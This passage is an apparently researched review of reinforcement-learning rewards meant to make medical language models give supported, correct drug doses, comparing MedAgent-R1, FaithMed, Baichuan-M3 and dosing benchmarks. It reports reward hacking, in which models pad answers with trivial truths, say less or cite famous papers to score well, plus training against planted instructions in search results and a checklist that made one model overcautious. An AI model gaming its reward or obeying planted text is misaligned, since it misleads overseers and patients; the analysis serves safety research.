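The safety gain may be weak evidence that doses improved. To test graders, *When Rubrics Fail* compares original answers with copies that contain one planted error. With HealthBench's own scoring criteria, the measure of how often the original scored higher was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the criteria caught least well, although the clinicians who reviewed them agreed that they mattered. Broad criteria did worse than those written for a particular question (0.54 against 0.61), and Chen and colleagues used a broad scoring guide of their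 own. The 13-point gain could come mostly from other advice, such as telling someone with new chest pain to go to an emergency department.

### How far to trust the figures

Chen and colleagues built the 800-question fabrication test themselves and used a language model, GPT-5.5, as the judge. GPT-5.5 played no part in the reward, so the trained model couldn't have learned its quirks. A second judge put the fabrication rate at 5.2%.

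Physicians reviewed 300 cited claims and found that 5.2% of the full model's claims and 29.9% of the outcome-only model's were unsupported. These rates match the overall rates, which is odd. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had judged fabricated, so the physicians' rates should have been noticeably higher. The paper treats their rates as confirming only the direction and rough size of the gap between the two models.

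A 14-billion-parameter version did about as well, with 4.3% fabrication and 78.4% accuracy, but the researchers tested nothing larger.

If 4.7% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, about 13% of three-claim summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can't show whether the model took its answer from the source or from memory. Their test with irrelevant passages suggests that the full model does use what it retrieves, at least on exams.

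### Scoring each step instead

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards good use of evidence without withholding credit for correct answers. The model works in steps that each end in a search or an answer. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marks each step against yes-or-no criteria. The researchers worked with clinicians to design these criteria around five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. An automatic procedure cut the criteria from 26 to 15 by merging overlapping ones and dropping those that almost every step passed or almost every step failed.

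Several criteria suit dosing questions. One requires the search query to keep any detail that would change the answer, such as the patient's age group. Another requires each cited claim to match its passage without relying on an unstated inference. A third requires the model to compare the patients in the passage with the patient in the question, a comparison MedAgent-R1's classifier can't make.

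For each step, the advantage is

A = A_outcome + 0.05 × A_process.

The first part is the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer. The second compares the step's marks with those of other steps that followed similar search results. A good search can therefore receive credit even if the model later misreads the results.

With a weight of 0.05, the evidence has little influence when the attempts at a question differ in correctness. For example, a right answer with an outcome advantage of +1 and a process advantage of −2 still gets a combined advantage of +0.90. The process marks matter most when all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, because the outcome then doesn't distinguish between them.

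Zhang and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models and averaged their accuracy over seven medical tests:

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (the prompt explains how to search) | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Outcome reward | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Outcome reward and one process score per trajectory | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Outcome reward and a process score per step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

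FaithMed beat outcome-only training by an average of 5.8 points, and nearly all of the gain came from scoring individual steps. The figure in the paper's introduction is 10.8, which doesn't match its results.

For the larger model, more than half of the gain over outcome-only training comes from MedCalc-Bench, the test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. This is encouraging for calculating doses that depend on weight or kidney function. Adding an imitation stage before the reinforcement learning raised accuracy on this test to 65.2% but lowered the average over all seven tests.

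The trained model still often failed to use evidence as the criteria require. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 41.4% on applying evidence to the patient, up from 23.3%, and 19.1% on assessing its decision, up from 9.0%. Because the training rewards these same criteria, some of the improvement may come from the model learning what the judge scores highly. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may satisfy the criteria and still make unsupported claims. They don't report a fabrication rate, so it's unclear from their results whether step-by-step scoring limits fabrication better or worse than MedAgent-R1's gate.

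### When the source is wrong

The main objection to rewarding supported claims is that a claim can faithfully repeat a source that is wrong, out of date or about a different kind of patient. In one of FaithMed's own examples, a 12-year-old has leprosy with four skin patches. The untrained model recommends three drugs, on the grounds that more antibiotics should cover more disease. FaithMed retrieves text that classes fewer than six patches as the milder form, along with a passage that gives two drugs for it, and leaves out the third drug, clofazimine. Zhang and colleagues present this as good evidence-based reasoning, and it follows the retrieved text closely. But since 2018 the World Health Organization has recommended all three drugs for both forms of the disease, so the untrained model's answer is closer to current advice despite its poor reasoning.

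Here the exam's answer key also seems out of date, so neither the outcome reward nor a citation check would correct the error. MedAgent-R1's reward could make such an error worse. If its library held an old label and the model produced the new limit from memory, the classifier would reject the correct figure because the label contradicts it.

Disagreements between versions occur in practice. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory, then had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, check each claim against passages from four European heart guidelines. The smaller model flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines, and 37 of these followed a different version of the guideline. A check like this can show that two texts disagree, but the developer has to make sure that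 the library holds the current version.

A source can also be correct and current but not apply to the patient. The blood thinner apixaban has a reduced dose of 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL. The 80-year-old man from the earlier examples weighs 60 kg, so he would qualify if he needed the drug. One of the questions in Chen and colleagues' test concerns a 55-year-old woman with a kidney clearance of 35 mL per minute. If she weighs more than 60 kg, she meets at most one criterion and should get the full dose. The source fully supports the claim "the reduced dose is 2.5 mg twice a day" in both cases, but a model that made this claim could still recommend too low a dose for the woman.

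Neither reward checks the source itself. (Baichuan-M3, a medical model covered in the next section, has its claims checked against outside sources during training.)

### Training on contaminated search results

Another approach is to plant bad information in the search results and train the model to reject it. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from MedAgent-R1's, applies this to general-knowledge questions. Each training example mixes passages that support the right answer with planted text, such as a false summary, a fact about a similarly named person, outdated information, or an instruction to the model.

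The reward is −1 if the model repeats planted material as fact, obeys a planted instruction or doesn't search. A correct and complete answer without these faults earns 1, and other failures earn 0. Long responses also lose points. The model therefore scores lower for repeating a false source's claims as fact than for failing to answer, which is the right order for questions about doses. MedAgent-R1's reward has the opposite order, and gives 0.61 to a wrong but supported answer.

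The training had little effect. The researchers used DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and tried two ways of detecting planted material:

| On 325 test questions | Before training | Text-matching rule | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with no planted material adopted | 22.5% | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Correct, whether or not it adopted any | 84.9% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
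| Adopted planted material | 72.6% | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| Followed a planted instruction (275 questions) | 5.1% | 6.5% | 5.8% |

None of the improvements remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and resistance to planted instructions didn't improve at all. The researchers trained each version only once. The test may also exaggerate the problem, because it can count a planted phrase even when the model only mentions it in its reasoning.

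Most answers were right but also contained something false. For doses, this would mean giving the correct maximum dose with a wrong dosing interval from another product's label. In an earlier pilot, the untrained model handled all the outdated material it was given, but good evidence accompanied that material. A search that returns only an old drug label is harder because the model has nothing to compare it with.

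Drug labels would suit this kind of training. A developer could plant last year's label, the children's version, or the label of a product with a similar name, and would know which figures were wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues didn't test anything medical, so it's unknown whether the training would work better in medicine.

### Does the checker notice a changed digit?

An entailment model that checks doses has to give a low score to "4,000 mg" when the cited label says "3,000 mg", even though every other word matches. Two papers give reason to doubt that it will. *EQUATE* (2019), a test of reasoning about quantities, describes the entailment models of its time as treating the task like a matching problem, which often works but breaks down in some cases. *NumPert* (2025) reports that current language models are still highly vulnerable to altered numbers in the claims they check, although including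 a few altered examples in the prompt helps.

Masimov and colleagues provide the closest medical evidence. They reviewed by hand all 606 claims that the checker flagged, with a clinician confirming the real errors, and found that about half of the flags were correct. The claims contained 59 distinct errors, of which 25 were wrong numbers, such as a shifted cut-off or dose. A single run of the checker caught 36% to 41% of the 59 errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These percentages are probably too high, because the 59 exclude any errors that no run flagged.

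A clinician who didn't know the checker's verdicts also reviewed 100 claims it had accepted and found five errors. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another answer left 130 out of a blood pressure target whose range includes it. All five errors were small departures from the guideline rather than inventions, and wrong doses are often small departures too.

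The checker caught 47 of the 59 errors over three runs when it was given only the relevant guideline and section, compared with 42 when it searched everything. A dosing system could similarly restrict the check to the dosing section of the right product's label.

Other results are more favourable. *When Rubrics Fail* also describes a checker that searches the web for evidence on each claim. It caught about 78% of planted errors that the scoring criteria had missed, and wrong doses were among the errors it caught best. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those flags were mistakes. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) reports a small test by the developers of a diabetes screening system, in which a language model caught 16 of 20 altered claims and accepted all 20 supported ones.

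Chen and colleagues don't report how well MedAgent-R1's classifier handles numbers. If it often misses a changed digit, training would reward the model for miscopied doses as though the label supported them. False alarms would also deny the model reward for doses it copied correctly.

Ordinary code could do part of the checking. In the *DIASENTINEL* test, fixed rules caught all 12 planted errors and raised no false alarms on 12 clean cases. For doses, a program could extract every figure in a claim, convert the units and look for the same amount in the cited passage. If the label contained only 3,000 mg, the program would accept "3 g" but reject "4,000 mg".

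A checker that only searches the source for the cited figure would still miss a figure taken from the wrong row. On the Cobenfy label, a search for "125 mg", the maximum for younger adults, would succeed whatever the patient's age. To reject that dose for a 70-year-old, the checker needs the patient's age and has to identify which row the number belongs to.

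## Checking claims against outside sources during training

MedAgent-R1's classifier compares each claim only with the text the model cites. In another approach, the model answers from memory, and a separate program looks up what it wrote during training. The program's findings become part of the reward. The model doesn't need to search or cite anything, during training or afterwards.

*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, February 2026) gives a detailed medical example. The model has 235 billion parameters, takes patient histories and gives health advice. Its predecessor, Baichuan-M2 (*Baichuan-M2*, 2025), learned from rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a judge model marks as met or not met. According to the Baichuan team, once that model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to earn the last few points, which raised the risk of hallucination. The fact-checking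 in Baichuan-M3's training is meant to counter this risk.

### From an answer to a penalty

Suppose the model writes, "Extra Strength Tylenol contains acetaminophen, and adults can take up to 4,000 mg of it a day." The training system processes the answer in four steps:

1. A small language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. Here it should produce one claim about the ingredient and one about the daily maximum.
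2. A search agent, which is a language model with a search tool, looks for evidence in authoritative sources such as clinical guidelines. It keeps searching until it judges that it has enough.
3. The agent labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.
4. The system turns the labels into a penalty.

The agent should mark the claim about the ingredient as supported and the claim about the maximum dose as refuted, because the product's label gives a maximum of 3,000 mg. A citation check could have accepted 4,000 mg if the model had cited a general page about acetaminophen, but here the model doesn't choose the source.

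That advantage depends on how the small model words the claim. If it writes "Adults can take up to 4,000 mg of acetaminophen a day", the agent will find plenty of support, even if that dose is unsafe for the particular patient. The same problem arises if the claim omits the patient's age or kidney function.

The small model also misses claims. The Baichuan team trained it to imitate GPT-5, which was too slow to use during training. The small model then found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, up from 30.5%, so more than a quarter of them never reached the search agent. A version four times the size found 73.0%. The paper doesn't report how many of the missed claims were doses, or how often the agent's verdicts are right.

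### Two ways to game the penalty

The simplest penalty is the share of an answer's claims that are false, but a model can reduce this share without correcting any false claims. It can pad the answer with obvious truths. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding thirty true ones cuts the false share from 20% to 5%. The model can also say less, for example by leaving out the dose the user asked for.

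Models can score well on common automatic fact-checkers by padding their answers with obvious or repetitive statements. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to write this way can easily produce text in which sources support over 80% of the claims. For example, a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating that he is a human.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw similar behaviour while training models at Meta. When they rewarded only the share of supported claims, answers became shorter and less detailed. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

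Their remedy adds terms for detail and relevance:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's, otherwise 0).

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and λ and μ weight the added terms. Across six tests of long answers, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points and the number of correct claims rose by 23%. But this reward treats all claims alike, so unless the judge notices a wrong dose, it lowers the reward no more than a wrong date does.

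The Baichuan team uses two different remedies, weighting each claim by its similarity to the sentences in the answer and scaling the penalty according to the answer's rubric score.

### Can the weight pick out a dose?

The system first groups claims that have nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group, which stops the model from padding an answer with paraphrases. The penalty is then

P = (total weight of refuted and uncertain claims) / (total weight of all claims).

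To calculate the weights, the system converts every claim and every sentence of the answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A claim's weight is its similarity to the closest sentence. The Baichuan team intends this weighting to penalize errors in core diagnostic statements much more than errors in side remarks.

It is hard to see how it could do that, because every claim comes from a sentence in the answer and so has a close match. For example, "Drink plenty of water" gets a weight close to 1 if it is its own sentence.

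The formula doesn't measure medical importance, so a dose might even get less weight than a side remark. The sentence "Adults can take 1,000 mg every six hours, up to 3,000 mg a day, and should avoid alcohol" yields three claims. Each resembles only part of the sentence, which could lower its weight. The paper doesn't publish real weights, but suppose a wrong dose has a weight of 0.75 and nine side remarks have weights of 0.95 each. The dose then makes up 8.1% of the total weight, less than the 10% it would have if all ten claims counted equally.

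The grouping could also leave out a dose. The Cobenfy label gives one maximum dose for younger adults and another for older patients, and two claims stating them would be almost identical except for the ages and figures. If the system grouped them together, it would count only one.

Jiang and colleagues weight claims by how surprising they are, given a list of obvious facts about the subject. "Acetaminophen is a medicine" would get almost no weight, while a claim about the maximum daily dose would get much more. This is closer to what a dosing system needs. However, the year chemists first made acetaminophen would also count as surprising, even though getting it wrong can't hurt anyone.

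For doses, ordinary code could find every claim that contains an amount and a unit and give it a larger weight. If the dose had a weight of 10 and each of the nine remarks had a weight of 1, a wrong dose would make up 53% of the total weight.

### Sparing weak answers

The second remedy scales the penalty by the task score, which is the rubric result on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = task score − λP, where λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (task score − 0.85))).

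The multiplier λ is close to 0 for weak answers and close to 1 for strong ones. The table shows the penalty for one wrong dose among ten equally weighted claims, which makes P 0.1.

| Task score | λ | Cost of the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0006 | 0.00006 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.099 |

The Baichuan team spares weak answers from the factual penalty so that the model can learn to reason before it is penalized for errors. Its experiments give some support for this approach. With no factual penalty, the model's HealthBench score rose to about 0.68, but its hallucination rate climbed to about 8%. A constant penalty reduced hallucination but sharply lowered the HealthBench score. The scaled penalty cut hallucination to about 3.5% and kept the score at around 0.665.

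The scaling is hard to defend for doses, because a wrong dose is as dangerous in a poor answer as in a good one, and models probably make more dosing errors on the questions they answer poorly. At a task score of 0.70, the penalty is so small that it matters only when competing attempts have nearly the same task score. A developer could keep the scaling for ordinary claims and always apply the full penalty to errors in critical facts.

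The penalty has almost no effect on answers with task scores below 0.75, and the finished model averages about 65 out of 100 on HealthBench, so many answers may go largely unpenalized. However, the team set its thresholds from the distribution of task scores, and scores on the training questions may have been higher than on HealthBench.

The rubric can penalize a wrong dose directly, because its criteria have weights from −10 to 10. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 50, a criterion of −10 for recommending an overdose lowers the task score by 0.2, twice the largest deduction in the table. This works only if someone includes such a criterion and the judge detects the error. HealthBench's own criteria were poor at catching wrong doses in the planted-error test described earlier.

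Scaling can also reward the model for giving a worse answer when many of the claims are false. If three of ten claims are false, an answer with a task score of 0.80 gets a reward of 0.78, while one with a task score of 0.90 gets 0.62. This can't happen when false claims make up 8% or less of the total weight, so it probably matters little for Baichuan-M3, but it could affect a weaker model.

Long answers also dilute the penalty. The small model extracted about 47 claims per answer in its own test, and one wrong dose among 47 equally weighted claims carries a penalty of at most 0.02.

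### No reward for an answer with an error

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise. An answer with even one dose that contradicts those pages therefore gets a reward of 0, however many true statements it contains.

The experiment compared this binary reward with one based on the share of supported claims, using general-knowledge questions and an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. AlpacaEval, in the last column, uses a judge model to rate overall answer quality.

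| Training | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The binary reward reduced false claims slightly more and harmed answer quality much less. In biographies, the model mostly removed false claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

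Saying "I don't know" also earns a reward of 1, which is useful for questions about doses. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3%.

A model can still game this reward by writing less. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and when Chen, Asai and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. Long answers also rarely receive any reward, because an answer with 40 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, has only a 13% chance of being free of errors.

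The two methods also treat missing evidence differently. With the binary reward, an invented dose for a rare drug can receive the full reward if none of the pages mentions it. Baichuan-M3 penalizes uncertain claims as heavily as refuted ones, so a correct dose for a rare drug lowers the model's reward if the search agent can't find it. That could teach the model to leave out such doses.

### Reusing earlier verdicts

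One round of training can produce thousands of claims, and searching for each one would be slow and expensive. The Baichuan system therefore stores its verdicts in a *cache*. For each new claim, it looks for an identical earlier claim, then for one with a similar embedding, and reuses the verdict if it finds a match. The share of claims with a match rose from under 40% early in training to about 80% later, and the cache cut external searches by about 85%.

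Reusing verdicts is risky when claims differ by one digit. Suppose one attempt gives the maximum daily dose of Extra Strength Tylenol as 3,000 mg, which the agent marks "supported", and another gives 4,000 mg. If the system treats the two claims as equivalent, it will mark the wrong dose "supported" too. If the wrong dose had come first, the system would have marked the right one "refuted". The error can repeat each time the claim comes up, so more training won't average it out.

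Embeddings seem prone to this kind of mistake. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on artificial financial text and found them generally poor at capturing numerical details, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. *SemanticALLI* (2026), a paper about caching for business software, warns that two requests can have similar embeddings but differ in the one term that matters.

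The Baichuan team acknowledges that the cache may treat claims with slightly different doses as the same, and relies on the grouping and weighting described above to deal with this. But neither step rechecks the verdicts. The grouping also uses embeddings, so it may make the same mistake. The weighting could at most reduce the effect of wrong verdicts on side remarks. The paper doesn't report how many cache matches came from similar rather than identical claims, or how many reused verdicts were wrong.

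A simple safeguard would be to reuse a verdict only when ordinary code confirms that both claims contain the same drug, numbers and units. Another option is to store the sources instead of the verdicts. To avoid live searches, Chen, Asai and colleagues downloaded up to ten web pages for each training question in advance, then compared every new answer with the most relevant passages. A dosing system could store the drug's label the same way.

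### What Baichuan-M3 achieved

The Baichuan team measured hallucination by running a slower version of its checker on the models' HealthBench answers. GPT-5 extracted the claims, and the agent ran a new search for each one, so cache errors can't have affected these results.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| Baichuan-M3 without the factual penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
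| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The factual penalty cut refuted claims by 48% and uncertain claims by 43%, but lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. At a refuted rate of 2.45%, an answer with 40 claims would still contain about one refuted claim.

The paper also reports a hallucination rate of 3.5% for Baichuan-M3, the lowest of the models it compares. This rate counts each uncertain claim as half a refuted one. GPT-5.2-High has a rate of 3.8% under the same formula, even though it had slightly fewer refuted claims.

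The test used the same kind of checker that supplied the reward during training, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning what this checker accepts. The MedAgent-R1 experiments guarded against this by using a judge that was not used for the reward. The results also don't separate doses from other claims, so the refuted rate for doses could be much higher or lower than 2.45%.

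The models answered from memory, without tools. The result is therefore relevant to people who use a chatbot without search, but it doesn't show how well Baichuan-M3 would read a drug label. Baichuan-M3's 2.45% also isn't comparable with MedAgent-R1's fabrication rate of 4.7%, which counts any claim the cited text doesn't support, even if it's true.

The Baichuan team also used probes to investigate why hallucination fell. The probes compare what the model wrote with the information it appears to have stored, though the paper gives few details of how they work. Among supported claims, 88.3% matched the stored information. Among refuted claims, the share that matched rose to 44.9% with the factual penalty; in these cases, the model had learned wrong information and reproduced it accurately.

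The team concludes that training mainly stopped the model from contradicting information it had already learned, and added little new knowledge. The team describes the remaining errors as predominantly "honest", although only 44.9% of them were classed that way.

If this is right, the method can do little about a dose the model remembers wrongly. A model that has learned 4,000 mg as the maximum for every acetaminophen product will keep giving that figure for Extra Strength Tylenol, or at best learn to leave it out. Looking up the dose could fix this, and the team lists closer integration with evidence retrieval as future work.

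### Checks that need no judging model

Some facts are simple enough for ordinary code to check. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, Goyal rewarded a model for citing references that exist. The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, had no search tool, so it had to recall the references. A program looked each one up in two large indexes of scholarly work, mainly by matching the title and authors.

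The reward was

R = (real references − 2 × fabricated references) / all references − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation),

or −1 if the answer had no references at all. After GRPO training on 1,479 questions about COVID-19, Goyal tested the model on 40 other medical questions, with four attempts at each. The share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number of real ones rose from 168 to 287. The results then got slightly worse with more training. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no such training did better, fabricating 68.5%.

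On a separate set of 47 references, the checking program accepted none of the fabricated ones but rejected about 7.7% of the real ones.

Even so, the model could have raised its average score by citing nothing. Goyal scored answers without references at −1 to discourage this, but the average answer scored −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best. Ignoring the small term for uncited sentences, citing references scores better than citing none only if more than a third of them are real. The model kept citing between seven and eight references per answer, but a different model, or this one with longer training, might have learned to cite none.

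The program checks only that a reference exists, and the model seems to have responded by citing famous papers. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the model cited a study on that subject before training, but afterwards it shifted towards better-known papers about anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. In a dosing system, a check like this would accept a real drug label even if it was for the wrong drug.

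### A reward for the dose itself

Code could also extract the dose from an answer and compare it with data from the drug's label. Nobody seems to have published a reward that does this, but several come close:

- *MedCalc-R1* (2026) rewards a medical calculation if the result falls within a permitted range and penalises it otherwise, with extra credit for being closer to the right value. A stronger language model also checks the formula.
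- Mao and colleagues reward correct dosage conversions, among other calculations, in the training environment described earlier.
- *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes 10,000 training examples on the rational use of drugs. Code extracts the answer from a structured format, and a model helps to check it. The main measure is whether the drug is right, with no mention of the dose.

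A model can get better at choosing drugs without getting better at dosing them. *Lingdan-V2* (2026) compares herbal prescriptions written by models with reference prescriptions for stomach and spleen disorders in traditional Chinese medicine. After GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's score for matching the reference herbs rose from 34.2 to 50.7 out of 100, but its average dose error also rose slightly, from 5.81 to 6.01. Dose errors fell in the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter models.

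The rule-based checker in the first section couldn't process most of the consumers' questions. Questions are easier to interpret when a label-based reward is used in training, because the developer can write them from the labels and so already knows the product, the patient's age and any other detail that affects the dose. The developer can also require the model to put the amount, unit, route and interval in separate fields.

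For the 70-year-old who asked about Cobenfy, the code would select the row for older patients and accept only 100 mg/20 mg twice daily. Giving partial credit for close answers would be a bad idea, because 3,250 mg is close to 3,000 mg but is the limit for a different Tylenol product.

This works only when the label gives a definite answer. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) notes that the treatment an oncologist chose may not be the only defensible one. Its reward therefore relies on a judge model that compares the attempt with the clinician's plan and scores the information gathered, the regimen and the reasoning from 0 to 5.

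An exact check on the dose also doesn't score how the model reached it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) notes that the right medication decision may depend on first checking kidney function, allergies or other drugs. A model that skips these checks can still recommend the right dose for one patient, then recommend the same dose for another patient who would be harmed by it. Varying the patient details across training questions would make this shortcut fail more often, but the developer would still have to reward the model separately for using the drug label.

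## What has been measured on doses and drug safety

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a model's dosing errors before and after reinforcement learning teaches it to look up doses, which would be the most useful measurement. Published results cover related measures, such as exam accuracy, choice of drug or general safety, and a model can do well on all of these while getting doses wrong. In the Cobenfy example, it could pass an exam on schizophrenia, choose the right drug and warn the 70-year-old about urinary retention, but still recommend 125 mg of xanomeline instead of 100 mg.

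The average hallucination rate can fall without any fall in dosing errors. Baichuan-M3's factual penalty cut refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45%, or from about 47 to 25 in every 1,000. If 50 of those claims were doses and five of the doses were wrong, the whole improvement could have come from the other 950 claims, leaving all five dosing errors in place. MedAgent-R1's 13-point gain in safety has the same limitation because it covers all kinds of advice.

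"Safety" can also mean something unrelated to doses. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes a medical model trained with a modified form of GRPO and tested on exams and on safety and ethics benchmarks. Kousar and colleagues note that MedSafetyBench, a benchmark of this kind, tests adherence to principles of medical ethics.

Two other studies come closer to the subject of doses, though neither uses reinforcement learning. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that writes the directions on prescriptions. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (Reis, Albergaria and colleagues, 2026), health professionals judged instructions written for patients.

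| Result | What it measures | Separate result for doses? | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoseBench | Decisions about the next dose of two painkillers | Yes | No |
| Review of 213 prescriptions | Mistakes in checking prescriptions | Yes, a count of wrong dosing advice | No |
| Pais and colleagues | Errors in pharmacy directions | Yes, in an offline review | No |
| Reis and colleagues | Quality of instructions for patients | No | No |
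| *RxSafeBench* | Drug choice | No | No |
| ATHENA-R1 on DrugPC | Knowledge of drug labels | Only the words "consistently high" | Yes |
| ATHENA-R1 on TreatmentPC | Drug choice | No | Yes |
| MedAgent-R1 | Exam accuracy, support for claims, general safety | No | Yes |
| FaithMed | Exam accuracy and medical calculations | No | Yes |
| Baichuan-M3 | Share of false claims, general quality of advice | No | Yes |
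| *SafeMed-R1* | Exam accuracy, general safety and ethics | No | Yes |

The studies with figures for doses did not use reinforcement learning, and the studies that used reinforcement learning give no figures for doses.

### Tests that isolate medication errors

DoseBench, the set of 230 painkiller questions from the first section, is the most direct test of dosing decisions. Kousar and colleagues also tested two recent OpenAI models on it, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra. They tried supplying the sheet of label facts, which stands in for a search, and also tried a checklist that reminded the model to check the strength, earlier doses, elapsed time, 24-hour total and any missing information.

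| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved (of 114) | Unanswerable questions recognised (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, question only | 62.2% | 26 | 29 |
| with label facts | 65.7% | 33 | 14 |
| with checklist | 30.9% | 0 | 40 |
| with both | 60.4% | 17 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6-terra, question only | 54.8% | 17 | 33 |
| with label facts | 67.0% | 17 | 28 |
| with checklist | 42.6% | 6 | 40 |
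| with both | 62.2% | 14 | 32 |

The label facts raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 3.5 points but also led it to approve seven more prohibited doses.

The checklist had the opposite effect. With it, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but became so cautious that it gave few useful answers. It was less accurate than a program that always answers "yes", which would score 32.2%. Combining the facts with the checklist looks like the best compromise for these two models, and it reduced wrong approvals for seven of the eight models tested.

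A model can wrongly approve few doses and still fail to reject many prohibited ones. Given the question alone, GPT-5.6-terra rejected only 55 of the 114 prohibited doses. For 42 others, it either answered that there wasn't enough information or gave no single most common answer over five runs. Those responses are safer than approvals, but someone who has already taken too much paracetamol needs a clear "no".

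*RxSafeBench* tests drug choice and has no questions about doses. It has 2,443 simulated consultations, of which 1,063 involve a contraindication and 1,380 involve a drug interaction. Each ends with three options: a drug unrelated to the symptoms, a drug that treats them but is unsafe for this patient, and a drug that treats them safely.

Guessing would score about 33%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 59.3% on contraindications and 38.1% on interactions. GPT-4 scored 42.9% and 30.4%. On interactions, seven of the eight models did worse than guessing, probably because they recognised which drug treats the condition and missed the reason not to use it.

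The test's answer key may also be partly to blame. The researchers treated a drug as safe if their database didn't list the risk they had written into the consultation, but the drug could still be unsuitable for another reason, or the database could be incomplete. GPT-4 screened the cases for realism and professional quality. Oddly, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored more than 10 points higher on contraindications than the 70-billion-parameter version.

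The newest model in the comparison is DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and none of the models could search. The scores are therefore weak evidence about how current models perform or whether look-up would help. Look-up might help a lot when the patient names another medicine, because the model could check a database for interactions between the two. When the dialogue only implies the risk, the model would have to identify the possible risk before looking it up.

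### What retrieval achieves alone

The clearest evidence that retrieval can reduce dosing errors comes from the review of 213 prescriptions described in the first section. On this relatively easy task, the model made 19 dosing errors without supplied drug knowledge. With that knowledge, only 10 prescriptions still had a hallucination of any kind, so at least nine of the dosing errors were removed.

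Reis and colleagues found no such improvement when they tested retrieval in a simulated version of the prescribing system used in Brazilian public health care. They wrote 16 scenarios that each called for one medicine. ChatGPT-4.0 and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote instructions for the prescriptions, and the Llama model also wrote them with text retrieved from official patient leaflets. 62 health professionals rated the instructions without knowing which model had produced them.

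| Model | Median quality score | Instructions that could lead to incorrect use | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 88.4 | 15 of 66 | 7 of 66 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.5 | 19 of 66 | 9 of 66 |
| Llama 3.1 with leaflets | 79.9 | 19 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

(The paper's abstract gives 19 cases as 22.8%, but 19 of 66 is 28.8%.)

With the leaflets, the Llama model hallucinated slightly less often, but just as many of its instructions could lead a patient to take the medicine incorrectly. None of the differences in the last two columns was statistically significant, and neither was the gain in median quality between the two Llama versions (p = 0.44).

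This is weak evidence that retrieval doesn't help. With only 66 ratings per model, the study couldn't rule out that leaflets cut incorrect use by half. It also didn't count wrong doses separately from other causes of incorrect use. Both models are at least two years old, and a newer one might make better use of a leaflet. The result shows why measuring hallucination is a poor substitute for counting harmful instructions directly.

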